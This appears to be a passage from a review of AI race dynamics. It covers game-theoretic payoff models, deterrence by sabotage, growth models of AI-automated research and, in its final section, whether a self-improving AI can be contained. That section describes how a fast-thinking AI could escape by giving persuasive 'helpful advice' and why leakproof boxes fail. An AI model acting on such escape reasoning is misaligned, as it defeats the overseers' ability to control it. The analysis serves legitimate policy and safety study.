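A smaller model shows why experts who agree that racing is dangerous can disagree about whether anyone can stop it. Two players each choose to race or restrain themselves. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth *l*, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The chance of disaster is *q* if neither races, *p1* if one does and *p2* if both do. Players who make the same choice have equal odds of winning, and a player who races alone always wins.

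q is 0.05 throughout. In the table below, the first column of payoffs uses p1 = 0.2, p2 = 0.3 and l = 0. The second uses p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.7 and l = 0. The third uses p1 = 0.4, p2 = 0.6 and l = 0.8.

| A player's payoff if | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint always best |
|---|---|---|---|
| both restrain | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.855 |
| it races alone | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| it restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
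| both race | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The 0.475 for mutual restraint, for instance, is a 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by a 50 percent chance of winning.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 0.8 instead of 0.475 if the other player holds back, and 0.35 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 0.35, although both would have preferred the 0.475 they would get if both held back. The chance of disaster is 30 percent when both race, up from 5 percent when both hold back. A promise of restraint achieves little because each side gains by breaking it, so an agreement needs enforcement.

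The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. A player who expects restraint now prefers restraint, because racing alone is so dangerous that it yields only 0.4, while a player who expects a race prefers to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and trust is enough to reach the better one, mutual restraint. But with these payoffs, a player should restrain itself only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

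In the last column, restraint is best whatever the rival does. A player who holds back against a racing rival is certain to lose the race, but its expected payoff is still 0.48, because the rival's safe AI would be worth nearly as much to it as its own. Joining the race would improve its odds of winning, but the increase in the chance of disaster from 40 to 60 percent would outweigh that gain.

The incentive to race depends on the value of losing, l, as well as on the danger. A player gains by racing against a restrained rival only if p1 is below 1 − (1 − q)(1 + l)/2. This threshold is 52.5 percent if losing is as bad as disaster, 14.5 percent if l is 0.8, and 5 percent if the player does not care who wins. Since l equals 1 − e in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, both models imply that a credible promise to share the benefits of AI would make restraint easier.

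### Which game states are playing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organization, models a race between two countries. Each country develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

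A country that accelerates against a baseline rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and bears a cost of c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is what the report calls a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt. The report's title mentions only one of these two results. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.1. The gain is then 3.2, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if they estimate the shared cost at less than 3.2.

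Restraint is never the best reply to a racing rival in this model, because both countries face the same danger whether one accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a different assumption would change the game. In the last column of the worked example, if a second racer left the chance of disaster at 40 percent, racing together would be worth 0.54, more than the 0.48 from restraining alone, and the game would become a stag hunt.

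Countries also choose more than once. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheats, provided that nobody knows which round will be the last. AGI weakens this threat because its arrival ends the game. The RAND researchers therefore added a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each round, along with the returns that countries earn from ordinary AI until then. If arrival is very unlikely, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain restraint, as long as countries earn more from ordinary AI when both restrain than when both accelerate. If arrival is likely, countries have more reason to pursue the prize and less reason to fear retaliation.

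This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to slow a takeoff once it has begun. AI that speeds up its own development would make arrival more likely each month, so the threat of retaliation would weaken as the stakes rose. Restraint probably doesn't pay better in the meantime either, since companies with better models attract more customers. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extended another set of RAND models to include cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment, and concluded that these could create conditions for cooperation.

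*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more hopeful. People who want the United States to race usually say that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that if this is true, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished, and losing control of the AI would be catastrophic. Even if neither happened, the few people in charge of the AI could overthrow their own government. The paper concludes that well-informed states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and it calls the situation a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

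They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for restraint alone. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will, compared with 67 percent in the worked example. An agreement could then hold even if inspectors missed a great deal. But this low threshold depends on assuming that mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone, which many officials would dispute.

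Katzke and Futerman also describe how the reasoning can fail. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it. To change that decision, an agreement would have to lower the 20 percent chance. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from most civilian AI work, partly because it would need enormous data centers. Telling them apart looks harder now that the companies automating AI research also sell AI to the public.

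*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by someone who teaches philosophy, makes a similar argument with payoffs that make it easy to calculate how much risk is too much. If neither side builds superintelligence, the payoff is 0. A side that builds it alone gains W if the AI is safe and loses D if it is not, so building alone is a mistake if the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad. One reader objected that winning could be worth much more to a leader who hoped superintelligence would prevent death from old age.

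How bad it is to lose has no effect on this dividing line, but in the worked example it moves the line from 5 to 52.5 percent. This is because restraint in the forum post means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody loses. In the worked example, both players keep developing AI carefully, and one of them eventually wins. Pacing is this second kind of restraint. If each country fears what would happen to it if it lost, countries may therefore find it harder to agree on a slow takeoff than on no takeoff, even though a ban would require them to give up more.

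In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue, without a payoff model, that a country that races risks being overtaken, provoking a war or losing control of its AI. In the worked example, war and loss of control would raise p1 and p2, and the fear of being overtaken reflects a low l. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing toward superintelligence and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Such talk could be decisive in a stag hunt, but it would hardly matter in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would race anyway.

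They also recommend sharing safety research with rivals, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Suppose, in the worked example, that better techniques reduce p1 from 0.6 to 0.2 and p2 from 0.7 to 0.3. Racing becomes safer, so the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma. The chance of disaster falls from 70 to 30 percent if the players were already racing, but rises from 5 to 30 percent if they had trusted each other and held back. Sharing safety research therefore helps when a race is under way, but it can undermine restraint that rests only on fear of an accident.

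### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also change the game by threatening each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state will sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, because its survival is at risk whether the rival keeps control of the AI or loses it. The threat of sabotage then deters every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

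Hendrycks and colleagues list possible attacks that escalate from spying and secret tampering, such as corrupting a model's training data, to open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally to missile strikes on data centers. They expect defenses to be impractical. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. They also have little faith in a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit.

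In the worked example's prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 0.8 and mutual restraint 0.475. If sabotage left the racer with nothing, it would deter racing as long as it succeeded more than about 41 percent of the time. But if failed racers returned to mutual restraint, they would lose nothing by trying. The threatened loss must therefore be larger than the advantage the racer was seeking. The prospect of losing a lot of money on a ruined project may be enough to deter a company. For a state that thinks its survival is at stake, the threatened loss would probably have to include a risk of war.

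That risk is the main objection to the proposal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then there might be little time to act, and earlier signs could be ambiguous because the same data centers may be serving ordinary customers.

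Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reducing the danger by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, placing data centers far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them. These measures would require much of the openness that a treaty needs. If the proposal worked, states would hold back the takeoff out of fear, but only for as long as each could detect and disable the other's projects.

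### Races with human players

Models assume that players calculate well, so experiments with people are a useful check. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in a race against one other participant. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, which players shared if they tied.

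Winners risked a setback that wiped out all their own earnings from the race, and the risk grew with how often they had chosen unsafe development. A winner who had chosen it in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that chance.

The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as people facing 60 percent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, did behave significantly differently from the others, but the paper's text and one of its captions give opposite directions for the difference.

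The strongest pattern, found in later exploratory analysis, was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. In the fullest regression, the opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 for a player who had just chosen safely and was in an average position. People in a stag hunt would behave this way if they copied each other into the worse outcome. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development. Falling behind made unsafe choices significantly more likely in only one of the main regressions, and only after both players had chosen safely.

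The rules also encouraged some risk-taking. Against an opponent who always played safely, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds would win the whole prize, and even in the highest-risk group that choice had only a 10 percent chance of causing a setback. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment left out the shared danger that can make restraint rational. It shows that people respond to each other's risk-taking, but not whether they would hold back to avoid a disaster that would destroy both them and their rivals.

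Wargames can bring out political reactions that a payoff table omits. Katzke and Futerman, who warn that a race could end in war before anyone won it, cite a wargame by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states that were falling behind regularly entered direct military conflict. *Infinite Potential*, written for RAND by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), describes exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through a crisis on the way to transformative AI, to work out how the United States should prepare. But the designers of a wargame choose the crisis and the players know that nobody will die, so the frequency of war in these games is a poor estimate of its probability.

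### Beliefs about risk

These models disagree mostly because they assume different values for their inputs. One input, the value of losing, is partly a moral judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which would set l at 0 or below in the worked example. They contrast it with the attitude of Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist, when colleagues feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. According to Katzke and Futerman, he said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Anyone with his values would treat even a small risk of extinction as a reason not to race.

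The chance of disaster is a factual question, but nobody knows the answer. According to the forum post, Amodei and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, have put it at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". If racing alone carried a risk of exactly 10 percent, a player in the worked example would race whether l were 0 or 0.8. In the forum post's model, a player who thought disaster nine times as bad as winning was good would be on the dividing line between racing and agreeing, so the same estimate can support either choice.

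The models also simplify the choice between racing and restraint. A developer can do something in between, such as delaying training by six weeks, and a government is made up of people with different preferences. A lone racer may also lose, since a careful rival with a large enough lead could stay ahead.

Disagreement between the players may be the greatest obstacle. Suppose that losing is worth nothing and that one player believes the risks in the prisoner's dilemma column, while the other believes the higher risks in the stag hunt column. The optimist will race whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist, knowing this, expects 0.15 from racing and nothing from restraint, so it races too, despite believing the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Warnings that persuade only the pessimist therefore don't change the outcome. The optimist would have to raise its estimate of p1 above 52.5 percent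 before trust between them could help.

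## Growth models of AI-run research and the value of a lead

In the previous section's games, the value of winning was an assumption. But how much a developer gains by being ahead depends on how fast AI improves once AI does the research. A three-month lead matters much more if AI makes several years' worth of progress in that time than if it improves only slightly. Most attempts to work out which is more likely start from a model that economists built for research by people.

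### From human researchers to AI researchers

The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that the growth of knowledge depends on how much effort goes into finding new ideas and how many ideas people have already found. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes Jones's equation as:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here dA/dt is how fast A rises. In models of AI research, A usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given amount of compute can do. L is research labor, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

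The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is less than double because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the field advances. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep efficiency growing by the same percentage every year, but when β is above zero that percentage falls, so the field has to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace.

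Once AI does all the research, better software adds researchers automatically. The amount of AI labor is the compute that runs it, C, multiplied by its efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β) if compute stays fixed. This rate therefore rises as A increases if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

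Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

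If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Efficiency in the model then becomes infinite after eight months. Doublings get shorter only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time, because the workforce doubles each time.

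Researchers usually summarize this with the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the returns are 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.05. The returns determine whether growth speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β.

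### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate the returns to research effort from data on the years when people did the work. If efficiency has grown steadily, the returns equal its growth rate divided by the growth rate of effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

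These estimates are very uncertain. According to Chan and colleagues, two of the three 90 percent ranges include values below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Counting papers also misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of language models that owes much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including such outside effort would raise the returns, because it probably grew more slowly. But they also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on compute, and the growth rates they used imply returns of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

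Chan and colleagues used the higher estimates to calculate how quickly research could accelerate. They averaged λ and β across the three fields, which gave 1.40 and 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency makes growth 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. After eight or nine doublings, or about 1.5 years, progress would be ten times faster. This would happen only if the returns stayed as high and nothing else slowed progress.

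The calculation leaves out any immediate jump in speed when a huge number of AI researchers start work. But a λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model normally assumes that extra researchers get in each other's way. With the same returns but a λ of 0.6, each doubling would take 89 percent as long as the last. Reaching the tenfold speed would then take about three years and 20 doublings, which is a millionfold improvement in efficiency, and software may well reach its limits first.

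Returns below 1 would not guarantee a slow takeoff either. In an example from Forethought with returns of 0.7, the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in less than a year. That might be as much as the best AI systems now improve in a year from software and extra compute combined, and the systems in the example would already match human researchers at the start.

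All these figures assume that AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that also applies while people do part of it. Progress can speed up without any growth in staff or compute if the product of three numbers is above 1: the returns to research, how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and how strongly AI capabilities respond to more efficient software.

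They estimate that AI research can sustain its own acceleration only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, makes the research at least 15 percent more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the current figure at about 9 percent. So they think the feedback isn't strong enough yet, although it has been getting stronger. This doesn't conflict with evidence that AI is speeding up research today, because developers are also adding people and chips.

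### Generation time

If Ord's exponent is above 1, the equation predicts that efficiency will approach infinity at a particular date. As with Bostrom's equation, the model must fail before then, but Ord points out that it could describe an acceleration for a while, just as an exponential curve can describe a population's growth before it runs out of food.

Ord found that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than the usual equation suggests, partly for a mathematical reason. If A grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A), it grows faster than any exponential but never reaches an asymptote. That could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. This case is fairly narrow, and Ord admits that a small amount of duplicated work could rule it out.

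His more important point is about generation time, the interval between an AI system and its successor. In Jones's equation, improvement is continuous, and each gain immediately helps with the next. But developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute. If each generation takes three months, and successive models multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, efficiency rises 1,024-fold in a year and growth is much faster than exponential. But efficiency is still finite after those four improvements, and it will be finite on any later date, because only a finite number of generations will have passed.

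To reach an asymptote, developers would have to fit infinitely many generations into a limited time. If the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would all fit into two years. But if they took a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total would grow without limit, even though the generations keep getting shorter. Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one, which they can do without getting larger.

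Generation time almost certainly has a minimum. Some loops are very short, as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around it, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would begin at today's pace of growth, accelerate as automation shortened each generation, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off as AI approached some limit. A waiting period would slow this by making each generation longer.

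Ord acknowledges that this doesn't make self-improvement safe. Even if AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, a decade of progress would take a year. His results also make it harder to recognize an explosion while it is happening. Suppose capability grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching an asymptote. A few months of data can't show which kind of curve a developer is on, because that depends on what happens much later.

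### Compute for experiments

AI systems that do research need compute to test ideas as well as to think of them. Past estimates of the returns to research come from years when compute was growing quickly. A self-improving system might multiply research labor much faster than anyone could build data centers, and then only one of these two inputs would be growing quickly.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. In a standard economic model where labor can partly make up for a lack of compute, they calculate that holding compute fixed divides the returns by three. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and progress slows after full automation. Chan and colleagues ignored limits on compute, so this objection alone could reverse their result.

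How much a shortage of compute matters depends on how easily labor can replace it. For example, better researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

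Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff during those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute can replace labor. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible.

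As frontier models grow, experiments may have to grow too if their results are to apply to those models. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of a frontier training run. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, so an explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced.

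The data are too limited to show which version is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess how much compute went into research, and assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training. As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that experiments took up 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

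Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that AI progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments of that size. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed down, and it did not. This is decent evidence that smaller experiments are useful. But total compute was still rising, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen if it stopped growing.

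Even a strict limit could allow a period of rapid progress. The same Forethought note calculates how fast software could improve if developers had unlimited AI researchers but no more compute. With an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, the maximum is about six times today's speed. Other estimates from the wider economy give maximums between 2 and 100 times. The note's author thinks a maximum below ten times is implausible for AI, a judgment he bases partly on conversations with researchers. He puts the chance of an explosion despite limited compute at 10 to 40 percent, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

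Compute won't stay fixed in practice, either, because developers spend revenue from their models on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. This reinvestment loop is slower than one that runs only through software, but it reduces how much a shortage of compute would slow progress.

### Other brakes on automated research

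Jones's equation also implies that research can go as fast as anyone likes if enough researchers work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be true. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Some steps in AI research also have to wait for earlier ones, and adding researchers helps little if most of them repeat each other's work.

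Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, uses "parallelization technology" to mean tools that let researchers divide up and combine their work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, they don't slow the explosion. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI itself improves, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only enough to support steady growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

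Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share their results instantly, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. But they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this on a large scale, estimates of the returns will be a poor guide to how fast an enormous AI workforce would work.

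Training time is a more familiar limit, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much it would slow a takeoff. Developers could use gains in software efficiency to shorten training runs, but then they couldn't use the same gains to train a better model. They could also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Ord's argument suggests this would help until the old model had little room left for improvement.

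Some tasks may also resist automation, in which case Amdahl's law applies. Cunningham and colleagues show that the result could be a short growth spurt. If AI can improve only one of two stages of training, progress surges while AI improves that stage, then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other stage too.

Chan and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results cheaply, such as in making models faster to run. It may help less with designing new kinds of model, because the tests are expensive. Difficult tasks would slow progress less as AI took over more of them. They cite a theoretical result by Davidson and others that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could still cause explosive growth. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

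### Forethought's simulations

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines some of these factors in a simulation. It begins when a developer can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed after that, and nobody pauses to check safety or legal risks. The authors ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges:

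| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more researchers working at once | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input is how many times the pace doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. These returns fall as software approaches its limits, so every simulated explosion eventually slows down.

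About 60 percent of the runs produced at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about 20 percent produced at least ten. About 10 percent produced ten years of progress in four months. The authors also tried a version in which developers had to retrain their models from scratch and another in which automation arrived gradually, but neither changed the overall results much. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless someone discovers a radically different approach to AI.

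The immediate speed-up matters as much as the feedback that follows. The authors assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress. If software suddenly improves eight times as fast, overall progress is about four times as fast, even with no new compute. At that pace, a developer could make three years' progress in nine months without further acceleration. The authors based their range for this speed-up on small surveys of AI researchers, a simple economic formula and their own judgment.

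The median estimate of 1.2 for returns is also less certain than it looks. It started at 1.4 for computer vision and was doubled because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. It was then lowered to 3 for fixed experimental compute, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger computers to design for, and to 1.2 on the expectation that returns will worsen as the field matures. Dividing by three to account for fixed compute, as Ho and Whitfill did, would have put the final estimate well below 1.

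The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. But the simulations show that a takeoff could be very fast and still limited.

### What a three-month lead is worth

If two developers follow the same path three months apart, and capability doubles every year, the leader is always 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as its rival.

Now suppose capability rises at a speed proportional to its own square. It is then inversely proportional to the time left before the asymptote. When the leader has 12 months left, its rival has 15, so the leader is 15/12, or 1.25, times as capable. The gap then widens quickly:

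| Leader's time to the asymptote | Ratio if capability doubles yearly | Ratio if growth goes with the square of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.19 | 4 |

The leader is never more than three months ahead, but a three-month lead becomes a larger advantage over time. Chan and colleagues' calculation shows a similar effect. Once the leader's research is ten times as fast as it is today, its software would be about 11 times as efficient as that of a rival three months behind.

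A lead can become valuable even if growth has no asymptote. If Ord is right about generation time, growth may accelerate for a while and then settle at a fast but steady rate. If capability then doubles every month, a developer with a three-month lead is eight times as capable as its rival, and that ratio holds until growth slows. If progress slows to a halt instead, the ratio shrinks towards 1 as the rival catches up.

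This example leaves out the copying and spying that Hanson and Kokotajlo discussed. If capability doubles every month, the rival would have to copy and spy enough to cut the gap from three months to about a week to keep the ratio at 1.19. That would be difficult if the leader kept its best systems for its own research. A rival might also make up for worse software with more compute. If the leader's software is twice as efficient, a rival with twice as many chips can run the same number of AI researchers.

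A large lead in software may not bring an equally large lead in power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve AI from the broader abilities that affect the economy. AI could become extremely good at making software more efficient while improving much more slowly at work whose results are harder to check. The leader would then dominate AI research well before it could dominate anything else, which would give governments and competitors more time to respond.

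Still, a developer that expects its lead to widen has a strong reason to race. Ord warns that self-improvement therefore makes a winner-take-all contest more likely. In the previous section's two-player game, a widening lead lowers the value of coming second, which makes racing attractive at higher levels of risk. Self-improvement also means that a developer loses more capability by pausing. If capability doubles every year, a developer that pauses for a month ends up about 6 percent less capable than it would have been. If it starts a one-month pause three months before the asymptote in the example, it ends up a third less capable.

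However, if compute, coordination or training time limits AI-run research enough to keep growth steady, a developer loses little by spending an extra month on safety, because its rival can't turn that month into a lasting advantage.

How much a developer loses by waiting therefore depends on when it waits and how strong the limits on progress are. On an accelerating path, a month's pause loses little at the beginning and a great deal near the end, so rivals would find it easiest to agree on restraint before they have clear evidence that they need it. They also have to decide without knowing which path they are on. A company that believes compute will soon limit progress can be patient, but perhaps only if its rivals believe the same.

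## Whether a self-improving system can be kept contained during a race

If containment were reliable, a developer would not have to choose between speed and caution, because it could improve a system quickly in private and release it slowly. The takeoff inside the laboratory might last only months, but everyone else would experience a slow takeoff because the developer was deliberately holding it back.

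Part of this arrangement already exists. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their research systems internally first, so they could automate much of their work without anyone outside noticing. This secrecy is a drawback even if containment works, because a foreign government that cannot see into the laboratory cannot tell whether a company is patiently testing a system or is about to use it. If the government fears a decisive strategic advantage, it may assume the company is about to use the system.

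### Why a box might not hold

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half-minute that passed outside. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of its own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. On this view, containment fails because the people in charge want to use what the system tells them.

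Speed alone may not be enough, though. A fast thinker can spend centuries on each message, but it still gets only as many replies as the people containing it write, and they can ignore it. A millionfold speedup is also extreme. In the Forethought simulations, AI researchers think 30 times as fast as people, or about seven months of thought per week. But Vinge considered a mind that was merely faster to be the weaker kind of superhuman intelligence. He doubted that a dog could reach any human insight by thinking for a thousand years, and he expected the stronger kind of mind to differ from ours as profoundly as ours differs from a dog's.

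Chalmers considered a stricter form of containment, in which developers build AI inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. He concluded that a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useless to people unless it affects them, and as soon as they observe it, information has left the simulation. That information can influence the observers, who presumably have the power to let the system out. He thought designers would also have to keep information about people from getting in, because a system that had read human texts could work out how to persuade people. Developers of language models have already given up this protection by training their models on enormous amounts of human writing.

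### What the computability proof rules out

Vinge and Chalmers relied on informal arguments, while *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical one. It proves that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this.

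A perfect harm checker cannot exist, because it could be used to determine whether any given program eventually stops, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every program. To find out whether a program T stops, someone could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program would cause harm if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would show whether T stops.

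The proof rules out a perfect filter but does not rule out strict containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A developer could prevent harm by holding back every system it had not proved harmless. That strategy would not meet the definition because it would sometimes hold back harmless systems too.

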